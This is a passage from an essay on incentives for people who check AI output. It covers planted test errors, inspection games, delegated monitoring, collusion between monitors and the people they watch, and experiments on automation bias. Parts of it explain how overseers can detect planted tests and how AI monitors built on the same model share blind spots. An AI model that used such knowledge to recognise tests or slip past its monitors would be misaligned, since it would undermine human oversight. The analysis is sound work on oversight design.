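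Reused mistakes include only errors that somebody caught, a further weakness that their paper does not discuss. If the AI regularly misreads one kind of policy and no reviewer has ever noticed, that error will never appear in a test, and the reviewer's score will be higher than her real detection rate.

If a reviewer can sometimes recognise a test, her effort on an ordinary file depends on how likely she thinks the file is to be a test. Yin and colleagues replace ρ in the effort condition with this belief. If she thinks the chance of a test is 4% when the true rate is 5%, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The incentive disappears only if she can identify every test before doing any work, because she then knows that every other file is ordinary.

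Even before that point, recognizing some of the tests can lower her effort and greatly inflate her score. Suppose half of the planted errors are obvious at a glance. Only about 2.6% of the remaining files are tests, so her effort on them falls to about 0.26. She corrects all of the obvious tests and 26% of the others, so she scores about 63%. Her employer would believe she was catching nearly two-thirds of the AI's errors when she was catching about a quarter.

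A planted error does not have to match real ones in every respect. Yin and colleagues point out that in proofreading, most of the work is reading closely enough to notice a mistake, and correcting it is easy. A planted error that is unusually easy to correct therefore still works as a test if the reviewer has to read as closely to find it as to find a real one. Planting errors in numbers takes more care. If the employer changes an estimated payout of $1,000 to $1,010, a careful reviewer may reasonably let it pass, but even a careless one will notice a change to $100,000.

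### Inspection games

A reviewer could also predict tests from their timing. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on verifying treaties. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain from breaking a rule. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the example of ticket inspectors on public transport in Munich.

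In an invented example, a fare is €3, the fine for travelling without a ticket is €60, and checking one passenger costs €1.50. If the inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay, and the checks would waste money. But if the inspectors then stopped checking, no one would pay and checking would become worthwhile again, so neither inspectors nor passengers can settle on doing the same thing every time.

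The game has a stable outcome only if both sides act at random. Inspectors check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, here 5%. A passenger without a ticket then loses €3 on average, the same as the fare. Passengers travel without a ticket with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine, here 2.5%, so the fines exactly cover the cost of checking. Some cheating always remains, because inspectors would have no reason to check if there were none.

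In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the transport authority was checking at roughly the rate the model recommends, and suggested that the checks were too predictable. Regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, and the inspectors paid too little attention to how passengers varied with the time of day.

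The same reasoning applies to planted tests. Suppose the claims reviewer values the effort of checking a file properly at 50 cents and loses $10 if she misses a planted error. Checking becomes worthwhile once more than 5% of files are tests. But if her employer plants an error in every twentieth file, she has a reason to check only that file and can skim the other 19, even though the average rate is still 5%.

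A fixed quota has a similar flaw even if the timing is random. An overseer who knows that each day contains 20 tests can skim for the rest of the day once she has found all 20. Von Stengel (2014) analyses games of this kind, building on one by Dresher in which the inspector must spread a given number of inspections over a longer series of periods. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by making a separate random draw for each task, so past tests don't help her predict the next one.

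The employer has to hide which files are tests but gains nothing by hiding how many there are. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir find in *Inspection games* (2002) that an inspector can do better by announcing and committing to a strategy. Without a commitment, an employer whose reviewers all worked carefully would be tempted to save money by planting fewer errors, and reviewers who expected this would check less carefully. If the employer is bound to a test rate slightly above 5%, the reviewer does better by checking every file carefully.

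All of these games assume that people cheat whenever they benefit from it. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment in which a significant share of employees behaved this way, but many others did not respond when the rate of monitoring changed.

### Sharing the cost of one monitor

Planted tests make one reviewer more careful. When many people depend on the same process, another question is how many of them should check it.

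Having more people check can make each of them less careful. Suppose several reviewers see the same file, any of them could catch an error in it, and each cares only that somebody reads it. The effort of reading is a loss of 1 to whoever does it, and having the file read is a gain of 5 to each reviewer. A reviewer working alone would always read it. With two reviewers, each would prefer to leave it to the other, and if both behave alike, each reads 80% of files, so 4% go unread. With ten reviewers, each reads about 16% of files, and about 17% go unread. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, a form of free-riding, in which people rely on others to do work that benefits them all.

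*Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) analyses a related problem in lending, modelling a bank as a monitor that many small lenders share. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), in its background paper for the Nobel prize that Douglas Diamond shared that year, calls this an entirely new approach to understanding banks, because earlier researchers had taken the functions of banks for granted.

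*Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) gives a simpler version with numbers. A borrower needs $1 million for a project that returns $1.4 million with a probability of 80% and $1 million otherwise. Only the borrower sees the result, and could keep some of the money by claiming that the project had gone badly. So lenders have to threaten to close the business whenever it repays less than it promised. When the project does go badly, they close it, which in this model destroys the whole $1 million. The average loss is $200,000, and lenders have to charge 31.25% interest to earn the 5% they require.

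A lender who monitored the business would know when the bad result was real, and could accept the $1 million instead of closing the business. But the money comes from 10,000 people who lend $100 each, and monitoring costs each of them $200. If they all monitored, they would spend $2 million to protect a loan of $1 million. Even if one person's monitoring could protect everyone, her share of the $200,000 saved would be $20, so nobody would volunteer to spend $200 on monitoring.

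Let K be the cost of monitoring once, m the number of lenders and S the saving from monitoring. If the lenders hire a monitor, they also have to pay D, the cost of giving the monitor a reason to do the job. Hiring one is worthwhile when

K + D ≤ min(S, m·K)

The total must not exceed either the cost of leaving the borrower unmonitored or the cost of having every lender monitor. In this example K is only $200, so whether the total meets this condition depends almost entirely on D.

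### How diversification makes the monitor cheaper

The lenders, who are now the bank's depositors, cannot see whether the banker monitors anything. In Diamond's solution, they treat the banker as they would have treated the borrower, and close the bank if it pays less than it promised. This achieves nothing with a single loan. The bank has to promise depositors more than $1 million to give them their 5%, so it fails whenever the project goes badly, and the chance of a costly closure is still 20%.

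A bank with two loans to unrelated borrowers can do much better. If it charges 18.875% interest, it collects about $2.189 million when one project succeeds and the other fails, just enough to pay its depositors the $2.1875 million it owes them. The bank therefore fails only when both projects do, which happens only 4% of the time. The banker also has a reason to monitor, because the $1,250 left over when one project fails would disappear without monitoring. There is a 32% chance of earning it, so it is worth $400 on average, exactly what it costs to monitor two loans.

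Keeping this banker honest costs about $100,800 per loan, of which $40,000 is the average loss from bank failure and $60,800 is profit beyond the cost of monitoring. (Diamond gives $140,800, but that adds the failure cost for both loans to the profit on one.) The $200 for monitoring brings the total to $101,000, about half the $200,000 that monitoring saves. The borrower pays 18.875% interest instead of 31.25%.

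D shrinks further as the bank adds independent loans, and Diamond shows that it approaches zero as their number grows. A bank with ten such loans at the same interest rate would fail only if at least eight projects went badly, a chance of about 1 in 13,000. A careful banker with only one loan can easily fail through bad luck, but luck averages out over many loans. The threat of closure then rarely has to be carried out, though it still makes the banker monitor.

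The saving from avoiding repeated work applies fairly directly to oversight. If 50 insurers use the same AI claims system and each has to spend $200,000 a year checking it, they spend $10 million a year in total. A shared monitor could do the job for $200,000 plus the cost of keeping it honest. Even if keeping it honest cost several times as much as the checking, the insurers would save most of the $10 million.

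It is harder to keep such a monitor honest than to keep a bank honest. Depositors know at once if a bank fails to pay them, but an insurer may never learn that its monitor missed an error, so it has no equivalent signal for when to penalize the monitor.

The reduction in D also depends on the loans being independent, and Diamond acknowledges that real defaults tend to happen together. If the correlation between the two projects is r, the chance that both fail is 0.04 + 0.16r. A correlation of 0.5 triples it to 12%. With perfect correlation it is 20%, the same as for a single loan, so the second loan does not help. The 50 insurers come close to this case because they use the same AI system, which will probably make the same mistakes at each of them. A monitor that overlooks one of those mistakes will overlook it at all 50 insurers.

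Hiring several monitors raises the same difficulty. If two monitors each miss 20% of errors for unrelated reasons, only 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, and if the monitors are identical, 20% do, the same as with one monitor. This example extends Diamond's model, which has one monitor and many projects. An organisation that buys two AI monitors built on the same underlying model could be paying twice for much the same protection.

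Diamond recommends that banks protect themselves against changes in general interest rates, because monitoring borrowers cannot affect those rates and a careful banker could otherwise fail for reasons unrelated to monitoring. By the same logic, making a monitor pay for failures that no monitor could have detected would raise what the monitor charges without making it more careful.

### When the monitor takes the worker's side

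Diamond's banker might be lazy but makes no private deals with the borrowers. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers what happens when a monitor can make a deal with the person being monitored. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer examines a sample and reports the faults. The employer sees only the delivery and the report.

If the worker and the engineer can't make private deals, the employer can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and reduce the worker's pay for every reported fault. But if they can make deals and each reported fault costs the worker $5, the worker would pay the engineer up to $5 to leave it out, and the engineer would lose nothing by agreeing. The employer then learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire an engineer. If the employer instead pays the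 engineer more for each reported fault than the worker loses, the two of them together gain from every fault and have a reason to produce more.

Tirole expects most of these private rewards to be non-monetary. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, in which foremen usually sided with their employees and gave their superiors little reliable information. In a claims department, a team leader might overlook employees skimming claims because the team's speed makes the leader look good, without anyone having to propose a deal.

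*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds deals in which the worker pays the supervisor not to look. These deals leave no false report for the employer to discover.

In Tirole's deliberately extreme example, the employer has no other information about quality. If the employer can observe something related to quality, such as later complaints, the supervisor's pay can depend on that. Tirole also argues that long relationships make private deals easier to keep, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. An AI monitor with the same blind spots as the system it watches could also fail to report errors without any deal, and moving it to another post would not help.

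### Testing the monitor

Planted tests can give a hired monitor's clients evidence they otherwise lack about whether the monitor is checking. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with each night's bills. If she paid him extra for reporting either a mismatch or a match, he would give that report without counting the money. A fixed wage would give him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

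In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights she pays him only if he does not. He cannot know which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

This arrangement also discourages reviewers from refusing everything. Suppose checking a file costs a monitor 1 in effort and 5% of files contain planted errors. Rahman's formula gives a payment of 20 for flagging a planted error and about 1.05 for passing an untouched file. If she checks, she earns an average of 2 per file, or 1 after subtracting her effort. She also earns an average of 1 if she flags everything or passes everything, so slightly higher payments make checking her best choice.

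The contract needs some adjustment when there are real errors as well as planted ones. Ann's rule would deny Bob his wage on a night when he correctly reported a theft that she had not staged. The monitor still has an incentive to report, because she cannot tell real errors from planted ones. If 1% of the untouched files contain real errors, an error she finds has an 84% chance of being planted, so reporting it is worth about 16.8 to her, while keeping quiet is worth about 0.17. But she would still lose pay for some of her most useful work. It would be fairer for the employer to examine every file she flags and pay her for real errors too.

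Planted tests also let the employer use Diamond's point about luck. A single test is a poor basis for judging a monitor, since even one who catches 90% of errors will fail it one time in ten. If the employer instead uses 50 unrelated tests and requires at least 40 correct answers, that monitor will fail about 1% of the time, while one who catches only half of the errors will pass about once in 80,000 attempts. The tests have to be varied, because the employer learns little more from 50 copies of the same error than from one.

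Collusion can still defeat planted tests. In Rahman's main model, the owner usually tells a worker, Friday, to work but occasionally tells him in secret to be idle, and a monitor, Robinson, has to find out which. If Friday tells Robinson his instructions, Robinson can collect his pay without checking. Whoever plants the errors therefore has to keep them secret from the monitor and from anyone who might tell the monitor.

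Rahman uses the model to challenge the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1972 that a monitor should own the business and keep what is left after paying everyone else. Rahman replies that if Robinson owned the business, he would have to pay Friday himself, and could save the money by never confirming that Friday had worked. The monitor who takes the test should therefore not be the person who sets it.

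Rahman proves that this does not require an endless chain of monitors watching other monitors, under reasonable assumptions such as people having a limited number of options. If a shortcut is impossible to distinguish from real monitoring, it must still detect the worker's idleness, so it does no harm. Payments like Ann's can discourage any shortcut that can be detected.

Ann has to be honest too. If Bob reported that the till matched, she could falsely claim to have taken money from it and keep his wage. Rahman's main model avoids this by assuming that the owner's secret instructions can be verified later. An employer could make planted errors verifiable by recording them in a sealed log before each shift and letting the monitor read it afterwards.

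## Experiments on how checkers are paid and held to account

According to the models, people will check carefully if they are rewarded for it and someone can catch them skimming. A field experiment on pollution control comes closest to testing this in a workplace. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have an outside firm measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which changed who chose these auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

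### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

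The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to new rules and kept the other 240 under the existing ones. Most of the 473 plants were textile factories.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules, so these plants could no longer choose their own. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

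Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the back-check readings, fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

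The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, but did not end them. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings at plants under the new rules still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when working under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Higher income doesn't explain it either, since a firm with more money had it for its work under both sets of rules.

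About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up, even if their auditors became more accurate.

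Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the findings, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India has since introduced national rules for environmental auditors. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* reports that these rules assign auditors to projects at random, but Mongabay India says companies can also hire auditors themselves. It also says the rules leave how auditors are paid to later guidelines.

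### Which part of the package worked

The Gujarat package contained versions of all three supports. Random assignment removed the main penalty for honesty, which was losing the client. The central fund hired auditors on behalf of everyone who needed a reliable report, and the back-checks tested those auditors. But every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, and Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test each part separately.

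They also doubt that some parts would have worked alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still made up the readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have benefited from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fees would not have covered the cost of the samples.

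The timing of the accuracy payments gives some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell during the first year, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its trend, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Because the payments began at all of these plants at once, attributing the jump to them assumes that nothing else affecting the plants' reports changed at the same time.

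There is weaker evidence that the back-checks also mattered. When the colleges began visiting plants that were under the old rules, auditors with a recently back-checked client became more accurate at those plants. They seem to have realised that the colleges might now check their work there too.

Back-checks re-examine ordinary items instead of planting errors, and in Yin and colleagues' model such spot checks do little when errors are rare. In Gujarat there was more to find, because 44% of the readings at plants under the old rules were over the legal limit. Auditors there also had to report a number, so a back-check could expose an invented reading even at a plant that met the limit.

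The insurance claims reviewer only approves or refuses. If a colleague re-read 80 of her 400 daily files and one draft in a hundred was wrong, those 80 files would contain less than one error a day for her to miss. The employer would need weeks of re-reading to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, but could do it much sooner by planting errors.

The auditors' failure was also mostly dishonesty. The experiment is good evidence that overseers respond when an employer changes what they gain or lose by reporting accurately, but it provides little evidence about whether the same changes would help someone who is trying to spot errors but is too tired to see them.

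### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein and colleagues tested their own proposal, a bonus for working a case out independently, on 180 people recruited online. Participants had five minutes to identify the objects in 30 distorted images, choosing from 16 categories. For each image, they saw an AI system's answer and confidence level. They could accept the answer with one click or identify the object themselves on a second screen that didn't show the AI's answer.

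The images came in three groups of ten. People and the AI did about equally well on one group, the AI did better on another, and people did better on the third. Overall, the AI was right about half the time.

Participants were divided equally among three pay schemes with the same maximum payout of £1.80. The standard scheme paid 6p for any correct answer. The flat bonus scheme paid 3p for a correct answer and another 3p for choosing to solve the image. The targeted scheme also paid 3p for a correct answer, but added 6p only for solving each of the 15 images on which the AI's confidence was below 50%.

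| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI answers accepted | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.643 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.573 |
| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Rate of "solving" an image but giving the AI's answer | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.318 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers, though the first row somewhat overstates the effect. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants who behaved most consistently, including any who never accepted an answer. Averaging their figures for the three groups of images gives about 0.48 under standard pay, 0.21 with the flat bonus and 0.33 with the targeted one.

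Holstein and colleagues report that both changes in accuracy were statistically significant, but each was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, a difference must exceed about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant by the usual test. The weighted test Holstein and colleagues used gives much smaller margins of error. The most encouraging result was a gain of 7.5 percentage points with the targeted bonus on images where people outperform the AI. That gain is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is also below 0.36, so the result needs repeating with more people.

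Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on images that carried a bonus and by 1.0 on the rest. These gains are too similar to show that targeting the bonus mattered, although Holstein and colleagues attribute the improvement to the targeting because only the first gain was significant.

The flat bonus also gave people a reason to cheat. It was designed so that accepting every AI answer would pay about as much as solving every image honestly. At 20 seconds per image, an honest participant would finish 15 images, get about half right and earn 45p, the same as someone who accepted all 30 AI answers. But a participant who clicked "solve" and then copied the AI's answer each time could earn about 90p if they were quick enough.

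Many did something like this. Participants said in their comments that they chose to "solve" images they would otherwise have left to the AI because they wanted the bonus. The rate of 0.454 in the table probably overstates the cheating, since anyone who honestly solved an image the AI had got right would also have given the AI's answer. Copying was less common with the targeted bonus, which applied only where the AI's answer was more doubtful.

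An employer choosing the targeted scheme would have to accept slower work. Participants in that group reported a higher mental load than those on standard pay. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 under standard pay and 17 under the flat bonus. Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on what happens to the unfinished cases. A claims department could pay other reviewers to handle them. If the remaining drafts went out unread, the more careful group could let through more errors.

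### Rewards and penalties for accuracy

Rewarding right answers is simpler than rewarding effort, but experiments with it have had mixed results. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

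In one of the five experiments, some of the 843 participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for saying "I don't know." A reminder of the stakes appeared before every question. Among people who could consult the AI, the stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16% and raised the share of "I don't know" responses from 2% to 8%. People who faced the same stakes without access to the AI said "I don't know" 41% of the time.

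At these rates, participants with the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, though they could have declined every question and lost nothing. They seem to have trusted the advice too much, unlike the reviewer in the threshold model, who saves effort at the employer's expense. In an earlier experiment in the same series, with no money at stake, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, although they answered correctly about a third as often. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer has a limited effect on someone who does not expect to be wrong.

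A bonus for the most accurate checkers had no effect on overall accuracy in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 2,784 people looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a supposed AI system had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. Half could win a 75p bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus was small, worth 7.5p on average alongside a fixed payment of £1.95, and most people may have assumed that they would not win it.

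The difficulty of the task may also have mattered. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Someone offered a bonus might read a table twice, but they couldn't learn the rules in the few minutes the task took.

Johann Laux, Fabian Stephany and Alice Liefgreen tested the effects of instructions and pay in *The Economics of Human Oversight*, an experiment with 307 people labelling data for AI systems. Clear rules produced more accurate labels than vague standards. A financial incentive also improved accuracy, and combining the two worked best, but the more accurate work took longer. An insurer whose reviewers disagree about what counts as an error would probably gain more by writing clearer rules before it pays bonuses.

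The effect of a bonus can also depend on what the AI system displays. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an accuracy bonus did not raise people's overall accuracy, with or without AI help. It did make people working unaided more accurate on items the AI had got wrong. But people who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgements did worse on those items than people working unaided, even when both groups could earn the bonus. People who saw only search results and evidence showed no such over-reliance. An employer could therefore get more from a bonus by showing reviewers the policy and medical notes before the AI's decision.

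### Holding people responsible

An employer can also make people answer for their decisions without changing their pay. In an experiment reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants missed fewer problems that an automated aid had failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the interface.

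The effect of accountability depends on what people have to account for. An insurer that asked its reviewer to explain every late file would be holding her accountable for speed. To hold her accountable for accuracy, it would need a way to find what she missed. In Gujarat, the back-checks served that purpose.

Checkers may need stronger accountability as AI improves. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. Bastani and Cachon's model predicts this pattern, which occurred here among people doing work close to their own profession.

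### Making disagreement costly

An employer can unintentionally discourage corrections by making them more work. Beck and colleagues asked half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. The others only had to mark it. The small extra step led participants to flag fewer figures and let more of the AI's errors through.

They also wrongly flagged fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall. It was slightly higher in a simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, but there was no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Participants had become more reluctant to object, much like the observers in vigilance experiments who adopt a stricter criterion.

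For an insurer, those two effects would rarely cancel out. In Beck and colleagues' task, the AI's figure was wrong in four of the seven tables counted in the results, so missed errors and false alarms had similar weight. If only one of the insurer's drafts in a hundred were wrong, fewer false alarms would save a lot of work, but the missed errors might include a wrongly refused operation. The insurer would have to decide how many needless referrals to accept to catch one such refusal, and a measure of overall accuracy would not show that trade-off.

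The experiment also gives some support to removing penalties for overriding the machine, although it tested extra effort rather than a fine or a bad rating. A claims reviewer who has to write a page of justification each time she overrides the machine has a much heavier burden of the same kind. Her employer could let her flag a draft with one click and have a colleague work out the correction. She would then have less reason to keep quiet about a doubtful file, though the colleague would need time to check more false alarms.

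Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, even though they raised more false alarms. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task, so the answers were not a reaction to it. They did not assign the attitudes at random, however, and sceptics may differ from other people in ways that also affect how they read a table. Based on this finding, an employer could avoid choosing only enthusiasts as reviewers, but the study does not show that encouraging scepticism in training would have the same effect.

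### Time pressure

A speed quota limits people's time and penalizes those who exceed the limit. Most laboratory studies of time pressure test only the time limit, usually with a countdown.

In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make it more severe, because participants' performance fell by more than the lack of time alone would explain. Overall, though, AI help softened the effect of time pressure. Hurried people may therefore do better with an AI system on average but worse when it misleads them.

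Shaw and Nave found that people could rely too heavily on an AI assistant even without a deadline. They gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong, and people who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times out of five. The pattern persisted in two further experiments, under time pressure and when the researchers both rewarded performance and gave feedback after each puzzle.

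Evidence is mixed on whether people rely more or less on AI when they have more time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes earlier research in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. Beck and colleagues cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had little time.

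These findings are compatible if time pressure favours whichever answer comes first. People need time to find a reason to reject the answer they started with, whether it was their own or the AI's. The claims reviewer starts from the AI's draft, so a quota would push her towards approving it if this explanation is right. If she had to record her own view before seeing the draft, the same quota might make her ignore good advice. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that varied both the deadline and whether people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

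Holstein and colleagues' experiment resembled working under a quota more than most experiments did. Its five-minute limit allowed 10 seconds per image, about half the time they expected an independent answer to take, so anyone who solved images carefully gave up the chance to earn money on others. Because all three groups had the same limit, the experiment can show how bonuses affect people under time pressure, but not how much they would improve if an employer lifted the limit.

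### From a ten-minute task to a career

Short online experiments are good at isolating causes. Researchers can assign pay schemes at random, control exactly when the AI is wrong and recruit thousands of people at little cost. Beck and colleagues' participants flagged fewer errors when a correction took extra typing, and little else could explain the difference. An insurer that changed its correction form for a whole department would be much less sure of the form's effect, because caseloads and staff would also be changing.

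However, these experiments mostly leave out rare errors. The AI was wrong about half of the time in Holstein's experiment and nearly always in Marcoccia's. A participant who checks such a system carefully soon finds an error, which is a reason to keep checking. A reviewer who gets one wrong draft in a hundred may read for an hour without finding anything, so a bonus that works on these participants could fail on her.

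The tasks are also too short for much tiredness to develop. Holstein's participants typically finished everything, including the instructions and questionnaire, in 12 minutes, whereas detection in Mackworth's experiment fell after half an hour. Participants don't have months to form habits or work out how to exploit a pay scheme, either. If many people found a way around the flat bonus within five minutes, employees with a year to study it would probably find more.

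A reviewer may also learn from experience which kinds of draft tend to be wrong, and she may care about her patients or her professional reputation in a way that people paid pennies to identify blurred images do not. Holstein and colleagues point out that online payments do not capture career prospects, relationships with colleagues or commitment to a profession. Those motives could make her more careful than the experiments suggest, but they could also make a competing incentive much stronger, because a bad speed rating that threatens her job matters far more to her than a 6p bonus.

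The Gujarat experiment avoids several of these weaknesses. It lasted two years, the auditors' livelihoods depended on the work, and the researchers measured changes in pollution as well as what people reported. But Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might weaken over a longer period, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Their results also come from a single, heavily industrial state where false reporting was already common.

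An employer could learn more by running its own trial. An insurer might drop the speed rating for a random half of its reviewers and plant the same kinds of error in everyone's files. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 20%, it would need about 290 planted errors in each half. With 20 reviewers in each half and four planted errors per person per day, that would take about four working days. It would need somewhat longer if, as is likely, each reviewer's misses are related. Continuing the trial for several months would show whether any improvement lasted after the novelty wore off. The insurer would also have to count wrongly stopped claims and keep the test scores out of performance reviews.

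## Experiments on sustained attention and rare errors

Dropping the speed rating would help only if reviewers could look carefully without that pressure. Laboratory volunteers are a reasonable test of this because no manager rates their speed. They still miss a large share of rare targets.

### Remedies that failed

The miss rates mentioned earlier, 7% for common targets and 30% for rare ones, come from *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Volunteers in the study looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs.

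Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many such misses were key-press errors. People who rarely see a target start answering faster, and sometimes press the key for "nothing here" even though they have noticed one. When participants were allowed to correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. If key-press errors explained most misses, an employer could solve much of the problem by letting workers do the same.

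Misses are harder to prevent when the search is harder. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues switched to X-ray images of luggage and tried several remedies, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists. They forced people to answer more slowly, had two people search together, put several targets in one image, and added a second kind of target that appeared often. None of these helped people find the rare targets. The failure of the pairs is perhaps the most surprising, but both searchers saw the same images, which rarely contained targets, so both had probably learned to expect nothing.

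One remedy that did work was to interrupt long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which they were common, and to tell people after each image in the burst whether they were right. Afterwards people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

### How a stricter criterion produces misses

Signal detection theory explains why detections and false alarms rose together. It assumes that every item gives the observer some level of suspicion. Suppose the claims reviewer's suspicion averages 0 for files without errors and 2 for files with errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Her sensitivity is the gap of 2 between those averages, and her criterion is the level of suspicion at which she objects.

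In 25 working days she handles 10,000 files, and 100 of them contain errors. Her results depend on where she sets the criterion:

| Criterion | Errors missed, out of 100 | Sound files stopped, out of 9,900 | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 3.3 | 90 | 5 | 95 |

She is equally good at telling faulty files from sound ones in every row. To make the fewest wrong decisions, she would set her criterion at about 3.3 and miss 90% of the errors. A criterion of 1 is her best choice only if missing an error is 99 times as bad as stopping a sound file. If a burst of frequent errors moved her from 2 back to 1, she would catch 34 more errors, but for each one she would also stop about 40 sound files.

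If tiredness instead reduced her sensitivity, halving the gap between the two averages, and she kept her criterion at 1, she would also miss 50 errors but would still stop 1,571 files without errors. An employer who tracks only missed errors can't tell these two problems apart.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become much less willing to report a target when targets are rare. This shift in criterion averaged 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with usable data. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

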